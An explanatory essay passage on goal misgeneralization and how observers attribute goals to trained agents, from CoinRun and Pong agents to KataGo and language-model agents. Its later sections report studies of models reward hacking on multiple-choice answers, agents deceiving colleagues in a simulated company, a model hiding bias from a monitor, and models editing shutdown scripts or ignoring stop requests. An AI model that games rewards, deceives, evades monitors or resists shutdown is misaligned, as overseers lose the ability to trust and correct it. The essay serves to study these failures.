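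In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, the agent causes the distribution shift itself. It collects apples in a grid while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that each destroy one monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was sensible. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced time without monsters and didn't make this mistake. An operator who watched only the start of each episode would have seen nothing wrong with the agents trained on 25 steps.

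A third example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables and then calculated an expression. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Shah and colleagues describe its unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering.

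Language models can also learn to pursue a proxy through reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. When tested on questions with shuffled answers, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and scored 31%. When it was trained on the same questions with shuffled answers, it scored 82%. Some models worked out the right number in their reasoning and then chose A anyway, so they could still do the maths. Several larger models largely resisted the shortcut. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents that learned to search the web for factual questions and run code for mathematical ones. A formatting cue had accompanied the factual questions in training, and adding it to a mathematical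 question made an agent search the web.

### How often it happens, and what training can do

These examples don't show how common goal misgeneralization is in practice. Shah and colleagues point out that they and others designed many of them to produce it. Later experiments have found that the amount of training variety needed to prevent it depends on the task. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough. In three similar grid games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to expose the proxy in two games and about 1% in the third.

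More varied training remains the best-supported remedy. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm, the agent learned to collect the coin anywhere in the level after training with it placed at varying positions in the last fifth. But it is hard to know what to vary, because every training environment has features that nobody thought of changing. Correct feedback doesn't solve this problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that a model trained to judge code from labels that are always right may learn to predict either what is correct or what the human engineer would say, and that the two differ only on code that would fool the engineer.

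Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method that automatically searches for the revealing levels. It uses regret, which is the most reward an agent could have earned in a level minus the reward it did earn. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A second program selects levels with high regret, so the mouse trains increasingly on levels where the cheese is elsewhere. They proved that an ideal version prevents goal misgeneralization on any mixture of the levels it can choose from. Practical versions prevented it in many cases where ordinary training failed, including the corner maze when only 1% of levels had moved cheese.

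The method needs a reward that is correct even in unusual levels, a way to reach or create those levels, and a good estimate of the highest reward available. In one version of Keys and Chests, a form of the method that estimated this maximum from the agent's own experience did worse than ordinary training.

Repair after training has had mixed results. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm that compared images from new levels with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for going right. After a person chose the right candidate, the agent trained on it briefly and got the coin 71.70% of the time. That is better than 59.13%, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Such a large improvement from brief training suggests that the agent was capable of the intended task, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires. Mishra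 and colleagues gave their biased models 200 more steps of training with shuffled answers. Many recovered on maths, but on a 50-question quiz on other subjects, one small model still chose A about 84% of the time in two of its runs.

### Is the wrong goal a goal?

Saying that the CoinRun agent "pursues the wrong goal" may repeat the mistake of the observer who saw it move efficiently and inferred that it wanted the coin. An observer who sees it move efficiently past the coin infers that it wants to go right, but the agent may be only a device that follows the rule "move right". A program that moved right at random collected almost as many coins, and Armstrong and colleagues saw their trained agent jump at the right-hand wall endlessly with the coin in view behind it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concludes that the examples conclusively show only behaviour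 that looks like pursuing a wrong goal, and that goal misgeneralization is often hard to tell from capability failure.

Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain what their agents did. The CoinRun agent might, for example, have been heading for a tall wall that faces left. The researchers argue that "it is enough to show that a plausible proxy objective exists". That is enough for their main claim, which is that training on the right reward doesn't guarantee a policy that pursues what the reward stands for. An agent that skilfully runs past the coin shows this whether or not its network represents a destination. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their definition doesn't require an internal representation of a goal.

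The reply is not enough to predict what the agent will do next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as ignoring the coin and going to the coin's original location. Langosco and colleagues had tested something close to that description by building levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right. An observer who had replaced "it wants the coin" with "it wants the place where the coin used to be" would have been wrong a second time. The description most like a rule, "move right", predicted correctly.

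The objection is weaker for the other agents. The mouse finds its way to the top right-hand corner of unfamiliar mazes, which justifies a goal explanation by Bennett's unity condition, although studies of such a network's internals complicate that conclusion. The Keys and Chests agent is similar, because it leaves its route to fetch keys wherever they are. Even the CoinRun agent does more than press one button, since it avoids enemies and holes in levels it has never seen. The comparison with random rightward movement doesn't measure this skill well, because it counts coins collected, not levels completed.

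The objection is strongest for the systems furthest from reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues apply their definition to an image classifier that learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow in the picture, and say its goal is to detect snow. As with the thermostat, the goal adds nothing to the rule. The same is nearly true of Gopher's habit of asking a question first. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, one model chose a harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when the researchers moved it to option B. Someone who saw only the first version might have concluded that the model wanted to do harm, but the rule "choose A" predicted both results.

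## Competent behaviour without one stable goal

The rule "move right" predicted what the CoinRun agent did when it could walk through the end wall, but it describes only one part of the agent. Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which trains two components together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. The learning algorithm uses those estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. An observer who predicts the agent's behaviour from its goal assumes that the whole agent has a single goal, but the actor and critic favoured different places.

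### An actor and a critic that disagree

Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with the coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a passable end wall, they were highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall. An agent that acted on these estimates would have stopped there, or turned back after passing through, but the actor kept moving right every time.

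So there are two candidates for the agent's goal, and neither is the coin. Only the actor matters for predicting what the trained agent will do, because its designers could delete the critic after training and the agent would play as before. The critic comes closer to valuing an outcome, since it rates one place above the others, but its ratings don't affect what the agent does after training. If training continued in levels with passable walls, the critic would matter again, since the learning algorithm would at first discourage each step beyond the wall. The goal an observer should attribute to the agent therefore depends partly on whether it is still learning.

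The original training could not have revealed the disagreement, because moving right, reaching the wall and getting the coin always went together. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one. An engineer who inspected only the critic and found that it rated the coin highly could still mispredict what the agent would do.

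### A mouse with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to control a mouse in a maze, each with the cheese in a region of a different size around the top right-hand corner. One of these networks controlled the mouse that ignored the cheese and ran to that corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, concentrated on the network trained with a region of five squares by five.

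They ran this network in 10,000 new mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They kept the 5,239 mazes in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, so the mouse had to choose between them. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others it headed for the corner, and in some it went to neither.

Someone who had watched the training would have said that the mouse wanted the cheese, and would have been wrong in more than a quarter of these mazes. Predicting that it would go to the corner, as someone might after reading only about the mouse that ignored the cheese, would have been wrong in more than two-thirds. Each description does fit some of the networks. For example, the two networks trained with the cheese in the smallest regions, of one and four squares, never went after cheese that was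 far from the corner.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the mouse's choice from the layout of the maze. Three distances were enough to predict it correctly 82.4% of the time in mazes they had held back for testing:

- the number of steps from the point of choice to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the point of choice to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right-hand corner.

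The shorter each distance was, the more likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. Predictions based on the three distances made a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing cheese. This is good evidence that the mouse's destination depends on the layout, though the distances leave nearly a fifth of its choices unexplained.

An agent can change destination without changing its goal. If it valued both places and discounted each by its distance, it would also take nearby cheese and ignore distant cheese. Such an agent would measure distance in steps, however. Only one route connects any two squares in these mazes, so once the number of steps is known, the straight-line distance gives no further information about the length of the journey. It still helped to predict the trained agent's choice. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese that looks close on the screen triggers pursuit,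 even if the walk to it is long. This part of their evidence is weak, because leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese lowered the accuracy of the predictions by less than one percentage point.

In the models of human observers that allow for changing goals, an agent may switch goals at any step for no reason. The mouse's switches follow a more regular pattern, so an observer can learn to predict them, but only by finding out which features of the maze affect them.

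### Finding and changing the mouse's destination

The best evidence that two mechanisms are at work comes from inside the network. Mini and colleagues examined a 128-channel layer about halfway through it. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Inspecting the grids by eye, they found 11 channels in which high numbers marked the position of the cheese.

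This pattern might be a by-product that has no influence on the mouse's moves. The researchers tested this by running the network on one maze while replacing the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from another. If the channels matter because they carry the cheese's position, the swap should change little when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the mouse should act as though the cheese had moved. At decision points in 200 mazes, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place and 40% of the time when it was not.

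A broader measure gives weaker support. On average over every square of 30 mazes, the swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was in a random place. Swapping 11 other randomly chosen channels changed them by about 0.6% and 0.5% in the same two cases. So the 11 channels probably carry the position of the cheese along with other information that affects the mouse's moves.

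Mini and colleagues also edited the network's activity directly. When they set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one of the 11 channels, to a large positive value, the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near its usual route to the corner. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct route to a square. Over all the squares of medium-sized mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had those probabilities, the mouse would walk straight to a target ten steps away only about 1% or 3% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they didn't find.

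Another edit weakened the pursuit of cheese. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activity in a maze with cheese and again without it, then subtracted the difference from the layer's activity while the mouse was running. The mouse then mostly behaved as if there were no cheese. They made a similar edit for the corner by comparing a maze with and without an open path to the extreme top right. Adding this difference drew the mouse further into the corner. The two edits also worked together without interfering with each other.

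The two edits worked separately, as one would expect if the mechanisms behind them were partly separate. But each edit worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it seek the corner less. If the edits had changed the strength of a desire, they should have worked in both directions. Subtracting the cheese difference may only have hidden the cheese from the rest of the network.

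So the mouse may have only one goal, the cheese, and go to the corner when it fails to notice any. The channel maps are evidence against this, because they marked the cheese in a variety of positions. When Mini and colleagues swapped in activity from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored that position even though the activity specified it. "It goes towards the corner unless there is cheese close by" fits the results better than either goal alone, but it is still a rough summary, since the unedited mouse often stopped short of the corner.

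### Following the other paddle

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. A trained agent moves its paddle to meet the ball and easily beats the built-in opponent. An observer would say the agent is trying to return the ball, and would expect it to do at least as well if the opponent became invisible.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions people can read. A program lists the objects on the screen with their positions, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and passes these to a decision tree that picks the action. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay,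 so the paddle's height and the ball's are over 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested ordinary neural agents, whose decisions nobody can read in this way. They made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it keep playing. The agents' scores fell to about the level of random play, although the ball was still visible.

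Researchers had already examined such agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent tracked the ball and aimed past the opponent. But these maps show only that an object affects the decision, not how the network uses it, so they did not reveal that the agent was using the opponent's paddle as a proxy for the ball.

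In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues made Pong easier by freezing the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. The table gives the average winning margin for agents trained with six learning methods. A margin of 18 means winning by about 21 to 3, and −15 means losing by about 6 to 21.

| Learning method | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes |
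|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The agents trained with IMPALA, which also used a different network, lost little performance, so learning to follow the paddle is common but not inevitable. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, their readable agents learned to play both the ordinary game and the version with a hidden opponent.

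An observer could keep the goal explanation by supposing that the agent wants to return the ball but mistakenly takes the other paddle as a sign of where the ball is. This fits only because the observer added the false belief after seeing the failure. A player who wanted to return the ball would also look at it once the other paddle stopped moving, yet most of the agents went on missing the ball even though it was on the screen throughout. They had succeeded in training because the other paddle indicated where to move, and moving there happened to return the ball. By Bennett's unity condition, returning the ball is a poor candidate for a goal, because the agents had no second way of reaching the ball when the first one failed.

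Blüml and colleagues chose easier versions of games. An agent that fails at a harder version may only lack the skill, but one that fails at a version people find easier probably depended on something that the change removed. To check which versions were easier, they had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games and then play both the original and the changed version. People did better on 13 of the 15 changed versions, including Pong, but most of the agents did much worse on most of them. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When the researchers stopped all the cars, most kinds of agent hardly ever got across, although an observer of the original game would naturally say that the agent was trying to cross without being hit.

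An agent can also fail at an easier version of a game because the change removes its main source of points. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and other dangers, the PPO agent's average score fell from 13,525 to zero. Delfosse and colleagues had found that punching monkeys earns more points than reaching the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. An observer who said that such an agent wanted to rescue the joey would have expected a rescue, while one who said that it wanted to punch monkeys would have expected a low score once they were gone.

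### Winning at Go and losing to a weak player

Orseau and colleagues explain a Go-playing network by saying that it wants to win. This explanation is even more natural for KataGo, a program that beats the best human players. KataGo uses a neural network to estimate its chance of winning from any position, and a search to look ahead through possible moves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. It won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than any human, but the opponent itself lost to human amateurs.

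In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, slowly surrounds it, and captures it all at once. An amateur would notice the danger in time. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from records of the games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his online games against a highly ranked KataGo program, and he also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

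If KataGo wants to win, we would expect it to save a group whose loss costs it the game. It failed to do so against this attack, but the goal may still be right. The attacker's winning rate fell from 97% to 82% when KataGo looked ahead more, examining a million positions per move, and to 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Looking ahead more should help a program that chooses moves for where they lead, but not one that follows a fixed rule from positions to moves.

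Practice helped too. KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original opponent then almost always lost. But the weakness came back in other forms. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences:

- They tested versions of KataGo that had practised on positions from the known attack. A new opponent still won 56% of its games against one from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
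- They put KataGo through nine rounds of training in which it and an attacker took turns to improve. A fresh opponent, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing, then won 81% of its games when the program examined 512 positions per move.
- They replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to see whether the original design was at fault. Ring attacks beat this version as well.

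Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that learns only by playing itself may never meet an opponent that tests how it judges rings. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a similar gap in ELF OpenGo, another strong program, which often misplayed ladders, a common pattern that beginners learn.

KataGo's mistakes in ring positions need not mean that it had a goal other than winning. One could object that its goal was only to reach positions that its network rates as winning. In ring positions, that differs from actually winning, much as reaching the wall differed from reaching the coin for the CoinRun agent. But every agent, human players included, can pursue an outcome only through its own estimate of how to get there. If a wrong estimate counted as a different goal, so would every mistake. It is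 more useful to ask whether the agent's choices improve when its estimate does, as KataGo's do.

### Agents that learned to plan

In other cases the goal explanation matches the mechanism, even though nobody built a planner into the agent. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

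Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. The network had no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching ahead. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They looked for each of these three abilities in turn.

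To find out whether the network forms plans, Bush and colleagues trained probes to read two facts about every square of the board from the network's activity. The first was the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the second was the direction, if any, in which it would next push a box off it. They checked these predictions against what the agent had done by the end of the puzzle. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, which shows that the network had already worked out much of what the agent would do. When the researchers drew the predicted pushes as arrows, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets, though some paths had a link missing.

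Bush and colleagues watched the arrows change and found evidence that the network evaluates its plans. In one puzzle, it began with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it would push a box to. To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers altered the network's internal representation of a plan, and the agent could then form and carry out the plan the researchers had chosen. The plans appeared during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before it moved.

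Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the algorithm in a similar network. Certain channels store the planned moves. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, forming part of a learned model of the game. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

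An observer who says this agent is trying to push the left-hand box to the upper target is therefore describing something the network represents and acts on. The observer may have to revise that description when the agent chooses a different target for the box, but the broader explanation, that the agent is trying to get all the boxes onto targets, covers both plans.

Sokoban, however, is a favourable case for planning. The network stores information in grids that match the board and computes several times before each move, and both features suit path-finding. Players who don't look ahead also do badly at the puzzle. CoinRun agents have less need to plan, because running right and dodging hazards is usually enough. Even an agent that plans may not have the intended goal.

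An agent may also plan in some tasks and not in others. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that larger language models plan more than smaller ones. But in the one family of models it covers, the models used different internal mechanisms for different tasks and learned to plan sooner for common ones. Finding a plan inside a network during one task is therefore weak evidence that the network will plan in another.

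### Telling the cases apart

The mouse, the Pong agents and KataGo all seem to pursue a single goal in ordinary use, and watching more ordinary use won't show how they differ. The observer has to change something, and the most revealing change depends on the explanation they are testing.

| Explanation | Example | What to change | What the agent then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several goals, switched by context | The maze mouse | Move the cheese nearer or further away | Goes competently to one place or the other, depending on the layout |
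| A chain of cues | Most of the Pong agents | Remove or freeze the cue, without making the task harder | Fails, although the ball is in plain view |
| A stable goal with gaps in skill | KataGo | Allow more time to look ahead, or practice on the positions it lost | Does better at the same task |

A few successes are not enough to rule out switching. In mazes like those that Mini and colleagues used, an observer who tested the mouse three times would have about a 0.36 probability of seeing it reach the cheese all three times, and might then reasonably conclude that it had one stable goal. The observer needs to test a range of distances, because the mouse's choice depends on distance.

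When an agent misses the expected outcome, the best clue to why is what it does instead. A mouse that passes the cheese and takes an efficient route to the corner is navigating competently to a different destination. A paddle that moves to the wrong height and keeps missing the ball shows no sign of another destination. Moving the starting point also shows whether the agent can find its way from somewhere new, as Langosco and colleagues did in their simple grid.

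Some agents fit more than one row. If a mouse failed to notice distant cheese and went to the corner by default, its lack of skill would look like a second goal. To tell a missing skill from a second goal, someone has to check whether the network registers the cheese that the mouse ignores, as Mini and colleagues did.

These tests work only if the observer knows what to change, and for years nobody did in Pong or Go. Pong is one of the most familiar benchmarks in reinforcement learning, but Delfosse and colleagues noticed that agents relied on the other paddle only after building an agent whose decisions they could read. Professional Go players had practised against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before they trained a program to look for weaknesses.

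## Reading goals into language-model agents

Unlike a Pong agent, a language-model agent can say in words why it acted, and it often explains itself before anyone asks. Developers make a language model by training a neural network to continue text, then training it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions. They turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a command line or an email account. Like the Pong agent, it is a policy, which maps the text it has received so far to its next words or action.

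A language-model agent's goal may come from training, as the CoinRun agent's did. It may also come from the prompt, which tells the agent what to do and can change with every use. Many models also write a reasoning trace, working through the task in words before they act. An observer can therefore consider what the agent writes about its aims as well as how it behaves.

### What an agent's own account is worth

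An agent's own statements can help when several goals fit the same behaviour. Suppose an agent deletes a large file from a company's server. It may be freeing disk space or removing the record of a mistake. If it writes in its trace that the disk is full, the observer can predict that it will look for other large files next, and check whether it does.

A language-model agent's words and actions both come from its policy, and nothing guarantees that the words describe what produced the actions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes a study in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint often made a model switch to the suggested answer, but the model's reasoning trace mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases. Some researchers took the omissions as signs of concealment. Summerfield and colleagues reply that nobody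 has established how often a trace should mention such a hint if the model is not concealing anything.

An agent's trace can also describe its action in a way that hides what the action is for. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated company in which four employees have their AI agents divide up some work. Private messages show that two of the employees, Alice and Carol, refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them. One of them has to work with him, and another agent keeps asking for reasons. Nobody tells Alice's agent to deceive anyone, but it can't be honest, keep her secret and get her the task she wants all at once.

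Of 140 agents running on openly available models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of those, 107 either made a false claim, for example about who was suited to the task, or presented a true consideration as if it were the real reason. These agents rarely stated an intention to deceive in their traces. Many noted the evidence against a claim and then concluded that the claim was a stretch but not false. Taraz and colleagues warn that a monitor looking for stated intent to deceive would miss most of these cases. Someone who read only the traces would learn what the agents wanted, but would think their methods were more honest than they were.

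### Signing chimps and actors

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine claims that models "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers raised her like a child. Researchers tended to write down the most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance.

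The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's signing also fitted the simpler explanation that he made signs almost at random until he got what he wanted. In one 16-sign "sentence", he repeatedly asked for an orange.

According to Summerfield and colleagues, research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and rarely specifies what would count as evidence. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

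They also suggest a control for experiments that give a model two conflicting instructions. The experimenter tells the model to recommend one dessert, then tells it that another dessert is better. If the model wavers between desserts in the same way that it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, both results may come from the same confusion, even though only the shutdown result seems alarming.

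Summerfield and colleagues object to mentalistic language because a model has no single character. An actor can play a gangster convincingly, and improvise new scenes in the role, without wanting to hurt anyone or being likely to do so offstage. Similarly, a model prompted to play a ruthless trader may lie to its manager in the story, but this doesn't show that the model has a goal of lying. They also question whether a model can "pretend" to share its trainers' aims, since pretending requires a true identity behind the pretence.

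The comparison with an actor is a good reason not to carry a goal from one prompt to another. It is less reassuring to an operator whose agent has real tools, because an actor's violence on stage harms no one, while an agent playing a ruthless trader can place real orders. As long as the prompt stays the same, the role's goal may be the right one for predicting what the agent does. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that models could scheme, and they call for stricter methods because they take the risk seriously.

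### When the beliefs are uncertain too

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) want to build a detector for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. To test a detector, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue that nobody has enough of them.

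One difficulty is that behaviour can mislead without a plan behind it. A stick insect's body fools predators, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player thinks the opponent will conclude.

Smith and colleagues consider a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. The model may have planned to hide its bias, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow task,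 but only further experiments could show which explanation is right.

We can infer a speaker's goal from a false statement only if we know what the speaker believes. Suppose a model tells a customer that a shop is open when it is closed. The model may know the truth and want the customer to make the trip, it may have the wrong opening hours and be trying to help, or it may have taken the conversation for a story in which the shop is open. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a model may give contradictory answers in two conversations and be honest in both.

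Observers of the hungry student and the food trucks also had to infer beliefs and desires together, but they could see which truck was in his line of sight. An observer of a language model can't tell which parts of its training or prompt it is drawing on. This makes its goals more ambiguous, and Smith and colleagues say that for current models, in the worst case, the evidence may not settle which goal attribution is right. They advise changing the situation slightly, in ways that should alter the model's beliefs, and checking whether its actions change as they would if it had the attributed goal.

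### Why some models blocked a shutdown

Researchers have followed that advice in detail in one disputed case. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models easy arithmetic problems in a simulated command line. After a few problems, a message warned that the machine would shut down when the model asked for the next one. Allowing the shutdown meant leaving the task unfinished. Some models interfered with it, for instance by changing the shutdown script.

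In May 2025, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported the results under the line "Increasingly smart systems really want to preserve themselves". Many people would infer the same goal, because the model did something that kept it running.

Palisade had also tried telling models in advance to allow the shutdown even if they hadn't finished. When this instruction was in the system prompt, the part of the prompt that sets general rules, OpenAI's o4-mini still prevented the shutdown in 23.4% of 1,000 runs. This seems to favour self-preservation as the explanation, but the model had also been told to solve the problems and submit its answers, and it wasn't told which instruction took priority.

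A team at Google DeepMind built a similar test, mainly for its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was to ask for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Without advance instructions about shutdown, the model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. In the rest, it tried actions such as submitting its answers early, saving its work or reading the shutdown script. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it complied in 84% of runs. In the other 16%, it always mentioned in its traces the need to finish the task or avoid losing progress.

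The team then made three changes whose effects should depend on whether the model wants to survive or is only unsure which instruction has priority.

| What the team changed | If the model wants to survive | If it is unsure of the priority | What it did in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated that allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | Some resistance should remain | Resistance should stop | Always complied |
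| Also stated that the model would be wiped and replaced | Resistance should grow | Nothing should change | Always complied |
| Went back to the earlier instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the task was done | The model should resist | The model should comply | Always complied |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs of each kind. The traces also suggested that Gemini was unsure whether it was supposed to get around the shutdown. In 89% of the runs where it disobeyed the instruction to allow the shutdown, its traces included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

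An outsider later tested both sides of the dispute in a one-week project, published on the blog of BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. In 100 runs using Palisade's code, o4-mini resisted about 15% of the time, with a margin of error from 8% to 22%. With wording modelled on Google DeepMind's, the rate fell to zero, though 100 runs without resistance are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The project covered only one model in one setting.

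These results are strong evidence against the view that Palisade's test revealed a robust survival drive in these models. The replacement warning is the most informative change because it raised the stakes for survival and changed nothing else. But a clear instruction could have overridden a weak preference for staying on, as the Google DeepMind team accepts. Palisade had also tried clearer wording, which reduced resistance without eliminating it. The Google DeepMind team also found some resistance when it tested Palisade's wording, so the outcome depends heavily on how the rule is phrased.

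The two groups disagree less than their headlines suggest. One of Palisade's researchers has said that the team never claimed a survival motive, and that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. Such a drive is not quite the same as confusion over instructions, because a model that edits a shutdown script to finish its arithmetic is choosing an effective way to reach its goal. Almost any goal is harder to reach once the machine is off. All the numbers in the table are consistent with the fear that capable agents will resist control for this reason.

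To predict an agent's behaviour, we need to know whether its goal comes from the prompt or from the model itself. If the prompt supplied the goal, an operator can rewrite the prompt and expect the behaviour to change, as it did in the shutdown experiments. If the model brings the same goal to every prompt, the problem will reappear under other prompts even after one is rewritten. Those experiments favour the prompt as the source for these models, but they covered only variations on a single task.

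### Shutdown requests in other tasks

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of situations and newer models. It inserted a request to stop at various points in records of agents working on programming and command-line tasks, then observed what seven models did next. The models could use a digital signature to check whether an authorised person had sent the request. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The rates differed a great deal between models. On the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B carried on 11.7% of the time and Claude Fable 5 never did.

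In a smaller set of runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and the instructions that went with it. On the command-line tasks, Fable 5 then failed to stop in 23.0% of cases and Qwen in 47.5%. Without a check, a request to stop could be a trick, so an observer who saw only these runs could be wrong to conclude that Fable 5 resists shutdown. When the researchers hid a fake request to stop in files that the agent read during its work, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 26 times out of 32 and Fable 5 once. The hypothesis that Fable 5 refuses orders it can't verify predicts both results better than the hypothesis that it wants to keep running.

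When the agents explained themselves, they mostly called the request suspicious, put the task first, or said they wanted to finish something that was nearly done. Kimi K3 was warned that its token budget, its allowance of text, was almost used up and that it should stop. It wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In the first set of programming tasks, 52.1% of the responses that failed to comply gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the explanations, and they caution that this sorting doesn't establish the agents' motives.

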